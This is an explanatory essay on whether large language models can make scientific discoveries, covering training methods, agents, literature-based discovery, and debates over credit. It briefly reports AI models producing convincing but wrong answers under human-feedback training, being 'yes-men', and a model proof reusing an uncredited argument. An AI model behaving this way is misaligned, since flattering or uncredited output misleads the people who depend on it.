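# Can large language models make scientific discoveries, or do they only synthesise the literature?

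## What a language model does and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on very large amounts of text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Scientists use them to search the literature, write code and draft papers. Some research groups and companies also have models propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. Researchers disagree about whether any of this is discovery, meaning finding a true and supported result that nobody had established before. Some think it is all literature synthesis, which means finding, summarising and combining published results.

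The answer matters in practice because a new result from a model takes far longer to check than a summary. A scientist can check a summary against the papers, but with a new result they have to find out whether it is true and whether somebody else found it first. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI systems a topic, the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the researchers had more research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs than they could review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimate that a full review would take them months.

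Some argue that hiring, funding and peer review depend on the assumptions that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it. Those assumptions are fairly safe if models only summarise. If models can discover, a funder has to justify paying a researcher rather than buying computing time. News readers also need a way to tell a new result from an old one that a model found in the literature.

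### How developers build a language model

Training starts with predicting words. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" as its example. Given "Mary", the program calculates how likely various words are to come next. Software compares those probabilities with the actual next word, "had". A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that "had" becomes a little more likely next time. The cycle repeats with "Mary had", and so on across web pages, books and forum discussions. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the text already contains the right answers.

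Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model keeps no copies of the sentences in its training data, and each example only shifts the numbers slightly. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

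Predicting words well takes more than grammar. To continue "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", a model needs a fact about the film. CSET describes a 2017 OpenAI project that trained a model only to predict the next character of product reviews. Part of the model became extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though nobody had trained it to do so. Knowing whether a reviewer liked the product evidently helps predict the rest of the review. One of the main disputes is over how far such by-products of prediction extend, and people who call language models "stochastic parrots" think they do not include a grasp of meaning.

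A model at this stage does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, using methods that have changed a good deal since 2022. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) hired people to write example conversations and then to rank several of the model's answers from best to worst. The company trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward for adjusting the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, partly because during this training "there's currently no source of truth". The trainers also preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which made the model wordy. This reward is awkward for science because it favours text that readers find convincing.

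Newer models also train on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics and similar subjects. They rewarded it when its final answer was correct and in the required format. They gave it no examples of human reasoning and did not constrain how it reached the answer. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches.

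This matters for the dispute because the model is no longer rewarded for matching what a person wrote. Guo and colleagues suggest that copying human reasoning would cap a model's performance at the level of its examples. Their result still falls short of discovery, though, because the examiners already knew the answer to every problem in the contest. The method also needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies mathematics and coding as the areas where the method works well, because a simple function can check answers there. Much of biology has no such function, and laboratory experiments are a slow and expensive substitute. Guo and colleagues' model was also weaker at writing and open-ended questions.

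### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. CSET's *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents* explains how developers let a model act by writing ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that treats some of the model's text as commands. If the model writes a search query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. If the model writes a program, the software runs it and returns the output. The model then uses the results to produce its next step. A language model that works in repeated steps like this, with tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment, is an agent.

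Errors add up over a long chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. In early 2024, CSET judged that agents were mostly too unreliable for real use.

That judgement is now out of date. METR, which tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the figure for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its late-2026 model, describes runs that last for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others and sometimes more than a thousand.

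The ChatGPT of 2022 answered from its training alone, so a test of that chatbot is poor evidence about an agent of 2026 that can search the literature, run code and check its own output. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a finding that a model cannot do something holds only for that model on that date, while a finding that it can do something lasts, since newer models build on what older ones could do. Positive results also call for caution. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear criteria that a computer can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work, which includes much research.

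### The stages of research

Eger, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Science with Large Language Models*, divide research into six basic steps. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. Reading: finding and studying what others have already done.
2. Choosing a question, often because the reading has exposed a gap.
3. Forming a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong.
4. Testing it, by experiment, calculation or proof.
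5. Interpreting what the test produced.
6. Convincing others, through papers, peer review and replies to critics.

Some of these stages are harder to automate than others, and *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements, which are often subjective and in no fixed format. Designing an experiment can mean searching a space of options that grows exponentially. Some tests require delicate physical work, which is still harder for robots than many intellectual tasks. Some goals cannot be defined, since two scientists may prefer different models of the same data as a matter of taste. Musslick and colleagues also argue that people should stay involved in choosing questions even if machines could do it, because the choice depends on what a society needs.

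People on the two sides of the dispute tend to have different stages of research in mind. Those who think models only synthesise are usually thinking of reading and writing up, which models plainly do, and of choosing a question, which these critics think models do badly or not at all. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) is enthusiastic about automating science but still complains that present systems rarely invent new experimental technologies or decide for themselves which problems are important.

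People who think models make discoveries usually have the middle stages in mind. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5, using protein design software without human assistance, matched or beat skilled human operators in one example and carried out every task that a scientist normally does there. Protein design suits such a claim because the aim, a molecule that binds to a chosen target, is usually clear before the work starts. A system could do all of this without ever choosing a problem. Whether one calls it a scientist depends largely on how important one considers the second stage.

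### Three positions

The most sceptical view is that a language model only finds, summarises and recombines what people have written, and that anything that looks new in its output was already in the literature or came from the person using it.

A middle position treats the model as a collaborator that can contribute new ideas, calculations or proofs, while people choose the problem, pick out the promising suggestions and judge the result.

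The strongest claim is that a model or agent system can be a virtual scientist that chooses questions, forms hypotheses, tests them and draws conclusions.

*The Evolving Role of Large Language Models in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field in nearly the same way, into evaluators, collaborators and scientists. It also separates research, meaning the organised workflow from picking a topic to peer review, from discovery, meaning the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and observation that produces new laws and concepts. A system might automate the whole workflow and produce competent papers that contain nothing new.

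*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language model agents produce a complete machine-learning paper, three of which failed. People chose which ideas to pursue, after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired the ideas. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the failures are evidence against the strongest claim as it stood then, but they don't show that later models would fail.

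King describes six levels of autonomy, from level 0, where people formulate everything and the machine calculates on request, to level 5, where a system identifies important problems and invents new methods without human intervention. King adds that a system's level does not determine the value of its results. A level 3 system, which runs experiments within a question that people have set, could find something important, while a fully independent one could produce work that is trivial or wrong. So a theorem that a model proves at a mathematician's request can be a discovery, even though nobody would call the model a virtual scientist.

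### Discovery programs before language models

Researchers were writing programs to make scientific discoveries long before language models existed. DENDRAL, which researchers at Stanford University began in the mid-1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data, which records the masses of a molecule's fragments. It combined rules from expert chemists with a search through possible structures. BACON, which *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) dates to 1978, searched tables of measurements for patterns such as constant ratios and products, and so recovered the form of well-known scientific laws. This was rediscovery, as King acknowledges, but it showed that a machine could carry out part of the process of discovery.

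In the 2000s, King's group built a robot called Adam that formed hypotheses about which genes in yeast encode certain enzymes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses. Musslick and colleagues, who include King, call Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. In separate work called literature-based discovery, researchers combined published findings that nobody had considered together and inferred links that no paper had stated.

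So machines had made new findings before anyone trained a large language model. But Adam worked in one narrow field that its builders had described to it in formal logic. Language models can work on almost any subject in ordinary language, and their builders do not have to decide in advance which hypotheses the models can express.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested the three positions in different ways, and a success in one kind of test can be irrelevant to another. Leakage and novelty are recurring problems. Leakage occurs when the answer to a test, or a close hint of it, reaches the model through its training data, its sources or the prompt. Novelty is hard to establish because a result can be correct and new to everyone involved, yet already appear in an old paper.

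| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What a success supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from training | Reason from how developers build models to what models can produce | A limit in principle, or the absence of one | Whether agents with tools fit the argument |
| Tests of literature work | Compare a model's searches and summaries with the papers or with experts' work | Competent synthesis | Any ability to go beyond the papers |
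| Predictions of unpublished results | Have a model forecast findings from after its knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains no text | Inference beyond recall, if there was no leakage | Whether the model could have thought of the study |
| Scientists' ratings | Have experts score ideas from models and from people | Ideas that experts find new or promising | Whether the ideas are true |
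| Research by agents from start to finish | Give an agent a goal and let it work through to a paper | Which stages a system can complete without help | Whether the paper contains a discovery |
| Laboratory experiments | Test a model's hypothesis on real cells, molecules or materials | A hypothesis that held up in that experiment | Whether earlier papers already implied it, and how many suggestions people threw away |
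| Proofs and algorithms | Check the result with a proof checker or a program's score | A correct result, with very little doubt | Whether it is new, and whether fields without a verifier will see the same |
| Disputed claims | Search for earlier work that already contains the result | An estimate of how supposed discoveries go wrong | How many unchallenged claims would survive the same search |

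## Where synthesis ends and discovery begins

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for a medical condition solely by reading published papers, none of which had proposed it. The case became the model for literature-based discovery. It is useful for distinguishing synthesis from discovery because other researchers have since tested the proposal and searched for earlier versions of it.

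### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold and cut off the blood supply. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how Swanson went through the titles of papers on this condition and on fish oil. The Raynaud's papers linked the condition to thick blood and to excessive clumping of platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. The fish oil papers showed that EPA, a fatty acid in the oil, thins blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

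Researchers call this the A-B-C pattern. A is fish oil, B is the changes in the blood and C is Raynaud's. Some papers connect A to B, others connect B to C, and nobody has connected A to C. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help find such links. The user supplies one set of papers on A and another on C, and the program lists the words and phrases that appear in the titles of both sets. A person then searches the list for a link that makes medical sense. Smalheiser (2017), in *Rediscovering Don Swanson*, says that laboratory researchers have used the pattern successfully, and mentions other ways of mining the literature, such as looking for analogies, outliers and abandoned questions.

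Linking two findings through a shared factor produces a guess, which may be wrong. Aspirin lowers fever and malaria causes fever, but aspirin does not cure malaria. Similarly, fish oil might not help Raynaud's, either because thick blood accompanies the condition without causing the attacks or because fish oil thins the blood too little.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College soon ran a trial. They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil capsules, without telling them which, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish oil group rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those with secondary Raynaud's, which comes with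 another disease such as scleroderma, did not. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

These are small numbers. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (2009) later pooled randomised trials of alternative treatments, including three of essential fatty acids, the group EPA belongs to. It found no significant differences for any nutritional supplement, but most of the trials were of poor quality. So more than twenty years after Swanson's paper, doctors still could not say whether the most famous literature-based discovery was true.

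### The inference or the trial?

In a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson wrote that the fish oil trial supported the main point of the earlier work, that groups of papers that don't cite each other can together contain new knowledge.

There were two claims. The first was that two sets of papers, read together, suggest a treatment that neither suggests alone. Swanson established this in 1986, and it would have been right even if the trial had failed. The second was that the treatment works in patients, which reading the literature could not establish. A discovery has to be true and supported, so the treatment could not have been discovered before the trial, and on the 2009 evidence it may not have been discovered at all.

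Combining papers can sometimes establish something new about the world. Doctors argued for decades over whether streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, saves lives after a heart attack. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled the trials in order of completion and found that the combined evidence was already statistically significant in 1973, after eight trials, and that 25 more trials barely changed the estimate. Someone who had pooled the first eight trials in 1973 would have made a discovery by synthesis alone, because the papers already contained the evidence. The fish oil papers, by contrast, contained a reason to run a trial but no trial results.

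Synthesis becomes a candidate discovery when it yields a claim that no paper makes. Whether it is an actual discovery depends on the evidence for that claim, which is sometimes already in the papers and sometimes has to come from an experiment. Whether someone worked from published text therefore has little to do with the distinction between synthesis and discovery.

### Tests for a discovery

A discovery has to be new, but a result can be new to the person who reads it, to the published literature, or to everyone. Most of the surprise people feel when they use a chatbot comes from the weakest kind of newness. The model tells them something they did not know, which somebody may have published years ago.

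Even Swanson's hypothesis may not have been new to the literature. Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007), in *Literature-Related Discovery*, doubted that so many people could study fish oil and blood flow without one of them thinking of Raynaud's. They point to a 1984 paper by Woodcock and others, "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease". That paper does not mention Raynaud's, but many hospitals list Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. Whether Swanson was first therefore depends on how broadly one defines the literature on Raynaud's. Kostoff and colleagues were promoting their own method, and I think they overstate the case a little. Most peripheral vascular disease comes from fatty deposits that block arteries, while in Raynaud's the vessels go into spasm, so a treatment for one might not work for the other. Still, their objection makes Swanson's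 inference look like a much smaller step.

A 2004 claim that a program had found new uses for curcumin, a substance in turmeric, failed more plainly. The proposed uses included treating multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, but Kostoff (2008), in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, found that papers from 2002 had already proposed curcumin for multiple sclerosis and for inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's. The program had searched only the subject labels that indexers attach to medical papers, which miss some of what is in the text. Kostoff's group checks a candidate by searching the papers on the problem, then the papers that cite the candidate, then patents, and finally by asking experts whether they have seen the idea before. The same problem has arisen with language models, for example when other people disputed the novelty of an enzyme finding by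 Claude.

A result can also be new to the literature but already known to someone. When Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published their method of public-key encryption in the late 1970s, they did not know that Clifford Cocks had worked out essentially the same method at a British intelligence agency in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, so no search of the literature before then would have found it.

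Newness is only one of the tests, and results can pass it and fail the others:

- A discovery has to be true. In 2011 physicists in the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result was new and the statistics were strong, but the cause was a badly connected cable.
- It needs support. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre of the planets in the third century BC. This was right, but good evidence for it came some 1,900 years later.
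- It should matter to somebody. Multiply two random 50-digit numbers and the answer is almost certainly new, true and easy to check, and nobody will care.

BACON, an early program that recovered physical laws from tables of measurements, fails in the opposite way because its laws were true, well supported and important, but not new.

Importance is the vaguest of these tests, and people will disagree about it. I would not require it for a discovery, but it matters a lot in the public argument, because a company that announces "a discovery" wants readers to assume it is important. Kostoff uses an older definition in which discovery produces "novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge". This definition requires only plausibility, rather than the truth and evidence required by the tests above, so many hypotheses would qualify. It also adds a requirement that people can understand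 the result.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought recombination counted as real creativity, whereas people who say that language models "only recombine" usually mean that it does not. Her book *The Creative Mind* (1990) described three kinds of creativity.

Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did. Exploring means finding new things that an accepted set of rules allows, as a chemist does when making a new member of a known family of compounds. Transforming means changing the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For two thousand years geometers assumed that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it. In the nineteenth century some dropped this assumption and got consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add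 up to 180 degrees.

A system that learns from text is very well placed to combine ideas from different papers. Swanson had to find by chance two groups of papers whose authors did not read each other's work, while a language model may have trained on both. Choosing among the combinations is harder, because almost all of them are worthless. When Kostoff's group redid the Raynaud's search without Swanson's statistical filters, they looked through about 270,000 phrases by eye and selected about 130 candidates, none of which they had tested on patients. Boden predicted in 1998 that AI would have less trouble generating new ideas than evaluating them.

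Exploring depends more on checking than on reading. A model can learn the rules of algebra or of a programming language from textbooks and apply them to cases that nobody has written down, but small errors soon lead it to break those rules unless something catches them. One would therefore expect models to explore best where a verifier can check their work, and worse in fields where wrong steps are hard to tell from right ones.

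Transforming a field is harder to get from text, since most of what a model reads follows the existing rules. It may still be possible, because the same text also records how people broke rules in the past, and a model could deliberately drop an assumption. Very few human scientists transform their field either, and most published discoveries come from combining or exploring. A model that never transformed a field would have a real limit, but it could still make the sort of discoveries most scientists make.

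### Having an idea and justifying it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone comes to an idea from the reasons for believing it. Hans Reichenbach named these the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification" in 1938. The names are confusing here because Reichenbach's "discovery" covers only having the idea. The standard example is August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. But chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds they could make from benzene.

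By this standard, a model's hypothesis can't be dismissed because it came from a text predictor, since even a daydream, which is a worse source, would be acceptable. But a model that only proposes hypotheses has done the part of the work that needs no evidence, and a hypothesis isn't a discovery until evidence supports it.

How much a model can do to justify a new idea by writing text alone depends on the field. In mathematics, the justification is itself a text, so a model that writes a correct proof has supplied both the idea and the reason to believe it. Checking the proof by computer removes nearly all doubt that it is correct. In medicine, somebody has to treat patients to test an idea. Many other fields fall in between, because a model that can run code can test a hypothesis on data that others have collected.

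How an idea came about sometimes affects how far to believe it. Suppose a system proposes 100 treatments, all of them useless, and researchers test each one at the usual 5% significance level. About five will appear to work. A reader who hears about one success, and not about the other 99 attempts, will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. This is less of a problem when a trial tests a single hypothesis that somebody picked for good reasons. So it matters how many ideas the system produced and how people chose among them.

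### Who discovered it?

Swanson's case involved at least four groups. Some researchers had studied fish oil and blood, others had studied blood and Raynaud's, Swanson joined their results, and the Albany researchers ran the trial. The Albany researchers may not have got the idea from Swanson. In their abstract, they give a different reason for the trial, that these fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, but abstracts don't usually include acknowledgements. Nobody suggested crediting the computer index that Swanson searched, because it had not generated any hypotheses.

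Language models can suggest ideas, so people now dispute who should get credit for a discovery. Typically a scientist poses the problem, a model lists ideas, the scientist picks one, and a laboratory tests it. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that the scientist's role can now shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, and that it is getting harder to tell whether such a system is a tool, a collaborator or a discoverer.

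One way to assign credit for a discovery is to ask where the information that singled out the right answer came from. If the prompt contained the key idea, the model mostly carried it out. If the model's first suggestion was right, and no expert had hinted at it, the model deserves most of the credit for the idea. If it made 500 suggestions and an expert spotted the good one, the model and the expert should share the credit. Hindsight can make a system look better than it was. In 1996 Gordon and Lindsay reported reproducing Swanson's result with a more automated method. Kostoff and colleagues object that, from the method's long list of topics, Gordon and Lindsay chose to pursue blood viscosity, which ranked high but not first. Other topics would have been just as logical a choice, and Kostoff and colleagues see no evidence that Gordon and Lindsay would have started with blood viscosity without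 knowing the answer.

Journals and conferences generally do not accept language models as authors, on the grounds that a model cannot be accountable for errors. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't tell us whether a model can make a discovery, because a model could be the only source of an idea and still be unable to take responsibility for it.

Both questions recur in a debate published in the journal PNAS. For *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of scientists for their views and then had them reply to each other. The groups were writing about models from around 2023, so some of their claims about the models' abilities are out of date, though their arguments of principle have lasted better.

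Schulz and colleagues compare a model to a knowledgeable research assistant. Assistants also make mistakes, plagiarise and fabricate, and scientists already have rules that require them to check the work, cite sources and hold authors responsible. Their best argument is that scientists already have to check information whatever its source, so models need no new rules. They would also let models do more than assistants usually do. If a system had a good record of picking fruitful research topics, they see no reason to stop it from doing so, within legal and ethical limits.

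Bender and colleagues think the comparison with an assistant is a mistake. They say a language model represents which word forms occur together, and its output contains no ideas because nobody meant anything by it. They add that a tool, unlike a person, can't take responsibility for its mistakes or learn from them. I think the claim about word forms is the weaker part of their case, because it seems to rule out a correct new proof, and a proof is correct whether or not anybody meant it. Their stronger argument is that papers are messages scientists send each other in order to understand the world together, so producing more of them is not progress in itself. They also worry that if everyone asks the same few models for hypotheses, everyone will get similar ones, which could slow discovery across a whole field even if each suggestion were good.

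Marelli and colleagues take a position in between. They think models can help generate hypotheses, because a model can draw on more literature than any one researcher. But nobody can fully trace where a model's text came from, so authors cannot be sure they are crediting the right people. They therefore propose that researchers say which model they used and how, and publish the prompts and responses where they can. This seems to me the most useful proposal in the exchange for settling disputes over credit, since readers could often tell from the prompts who had the idea. Marelli and colleagues also warn that checking a model's text can use up the time saved in writing it.

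Botvinick and Gershman ask what people should want models to do, even if models could do everything. They would keep two things for humans, choosing problems and understanding nature. People should choose the problems, they argue, because judgements about what is worth studying depend on values, and values change. Scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disease or genetics in the service of eugenics, and Botvinick and Gershman want people to be the ones who make such changes. Their concern about understanding is that an AI system might predict some part of nature perfectly without anybody learning why the predictions work. This may be fine for an engineer, but they argue that the aim of basic science is for people to understand the world.

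Schulz and colleagues answer only the point about choosing problems. They say scientists should accept any help they can get, since nobody knows in advance which directions will be fruitful. The point about understanding is harder to dismiss, and it relates to the word "intelligible" in the older definition. A theorem with a computer-checked proof that no mathematician can follow would be new, true and supported, so I would call it a discovery. Botvinick and Gershman could agree and still say that mathematicians had more work to do.

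## Arguments from how language models are trained

Some sceptics think the way language models learn rules out discovery, so nobody needs to test whether they can make one. They argue that training teaches a model to predict text, so it can only rearrange what people have written, and a rearrangement is not new knowledge.

### The stochastic parrot

The argument usually comes with the phrase "stochastic (random) parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), which was about models such as GPT-3 and appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. The paper argues that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model's training data contains only the forms. When people talk, they intend something and have some idea of what the listener already believes. According to the paper, a model does neither, and its text seems coherent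 because readers automatically look for meaning in fluent language. The paper concludes that a language model is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how those forms tend to combine.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* hardly discusses scientific discovery. It warns about the cost of training, biased data and readers trusting text that nobody is accountable for. To conclude from it that models cannot discover anything, one must also assume that a system without access to meaning can only rearrange text, and that rearranging text never produces new knowledge. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* suggests that people still argue about the phrase "stochastic parrot" because it was never clearly defined, and the critique fails on some readings and holds on others.

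Language models may well lack meaning in the sense that Bender, Gebru and colleagues intend. Their definition comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in which meaning links an expression to what somebody wants to communicate about something outside language. But a program can discover something without meaning in this sense. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, purely by manipulating symbols.

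The description of training is also out of date. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the parrot label described models that had learned to predict text and had little further training. *polly wants a better argument* goes further, arguing that even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their argument does not apply to any major model since 2023. An agent that runs a program and reads the result gets information that no author put into its training text.

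The weakest of these arguments is that rearranging old text never yields new knowledge, because people also make discoveries by recombining existing ideas. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) gives a recent example. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced, with Levent Alpöge, an AI-assisted result that solutions of the Euler equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks mathematicians should take pride when a model's output contains a new idea, rather than feel redundant. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that a model's proof improved the best estimate of how tightly certain balls can pack together by using an uncredited argument from a 2016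 paper. The missing credit is a real fault, but the estimate was still better than the old one.

This reply shows only that recombining can lead to discovery. A model that recombines badly, or cannot tell a good combination from a worthless one, would still discover nothing.

### Good answers and new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, raised a different objection in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. He disputed a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf agrees that models answer questions very well, but expects them to become "yes-men on servers" that rarely challenge what they have learned.

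Wolf drew the argument from personal experience as a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but became a mediocre researcher, finding it hard to doubt anything in the textbooks. On this view, great science takes more than being a good student. Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun when nearly every authority held the opposite, and training a model towards accepted answers does not encourage it to do the same. Wolf says current models do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill gaps between things people already know. Popular tests encourage this because they consist of hard questions with known answers.

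Wolf's historical examples support his argument less than they seem to. Copernicus had read that some ancient Greeks thought the Earth moved, and cited them, so the idea was in his "training data" as a minority view. Wolf also says scientists took 25 years to see that CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, could be used to edit genes, as Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed in 2012. But researchers confirmed its immune function only in 2007, and biologists already wanted better ways to cut DNA at chosen places. Matching a known mechanism to a known need is important work, but a system trained on both literatures might find such a match.

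Wolf also wrote that, as of early 2025, models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a map built from polynomials can be undone (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*). Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, so the model evidently did not just repeat the usual expectation that it was true. But another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem.

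This fits the part of Wolf's argument that has held up best, which concerns who asks the question. Wolf had already predicted that a model would soon write a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said that this would not count as an Einstein-level breakthrough. In Wolf's view, Move 37, a surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, did not count either, because the rules of Go had set the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Wolf thinks inventing a game like Go is the harder achievement. Further proofs of known conjectures, however hard, are therefore not evidence against Wolf's argument.

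Some mathematicians who test models also see a gap between answering set questions and doing research. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In a round-up that month, Anthropic (2026) relayed the organisers' warning that most research consists of working out what the question is.

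Wolf, though, argues that models will not produce scientific revolutions "until we find a way to incentivize them" to question their knowledge, which leaves open that someone will find one. He suggests a test in which a model that has never seen a recent discovery works on the topic and researchers see whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits this would be hard to run, since models train on nearly everything people have written.

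Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks better incentives would not be enough. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), he accepts that a computer can make discoveries in a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data, including some that people could not make. He argues that this leaves out part of the work of science. For example, the early program BACON found Kepler's laws in data that already fitted them, whereas astronomers had to decide which observations were data and which were noise. Collins argues that scientists make such decisions as members of a community, which invents new language when it meets unforeseen problems, and that a model does not belong to one.

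A model can easily coin a word, so the argument depends on whether scientists would adopt the word and argue about it with the model, which is a prediction about scientists as much as about software. Collins also concedes a great deal, since much published science addresses problems that a community has already framed.

### A generator and a verifier

Training that rewards correct answers, as with DeepSeek's R1, takes a model beyond imitation. Nobody has to know the answers in advance. For example, a proof checker can confirm a new proof, so developers can reward a model for solving problems that no person has solved.

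A verifier is also useful after training. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in a thousand attempts. Without a verifier, its answers are of little use because nobody can tell which one is right. A verifier can only check answers it is given, so it needs the model to propose them. If the model makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%, and the verifier can pick out the correct answer. Together they can therefore find an answer that was not in the training data or built into the verifier. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in mathematics because it adds precision to the insights of machine learning.

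Generating many candidate answers and checking them with a verifier can fail in two ways. If the model's chance of a correct answer is one in a trillion, no realistic number of attempts will be enough, so the model has to make good guesses. The verifier also has to be strict, because among thousands of candidates even a small rate of false passes would leave the one correct answer hidden among many wrong ones.

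Verification can also be too expensive to repeat thousands of times. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. A language model gives high probability to designs that look plausible, but how plausible a design looks is often unrelated to how well it performs in an experiment. The system therefore adds a statistical model that learns from every experiment so far and predicts how well each new design will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. It uses its limited experiments to test designs that are either promising or informative, and the language model uses the results to propose new designs.

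Yu and colleagues compared their combination of a language model and a statistical search with a language model that reflected on its own results. The combined system reduced the error of a small neural network about 2.4 times as much, and its antibody designs had 18.2% lower binding energy, where lower is better. On molecules that had to satisfy several aims at once, it scored 62.4% above the language model alone and 63.1% above a standard statistical search alone. The molecule result is the most informative, because the language model and the search did about equally badly on their own. Yu and colleagues say their approach does not cover discoveries where nobody can yet specify the search space, the goal or the way of evaluating it. Wolf and Collins would probably say that the important discoveries are of this kind.

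### Monofacts and false statements

A model that generates new statements is worth running only if enough of them are true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how often a model trained to predict text can be expected to produce new false statements, even if all its training documents were true.

Their main quantity is the share of monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If ten documents each state one fact, and two facts appear twice, one appears three times and three appear once, the monofact rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, then gives the next document from the same source roughly a 30% chance of stating a fact that is not yet in the collection. Similarly, if half the birds on a birdwatcher's list belong to species seen only once, the next bird will often be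 a new species.

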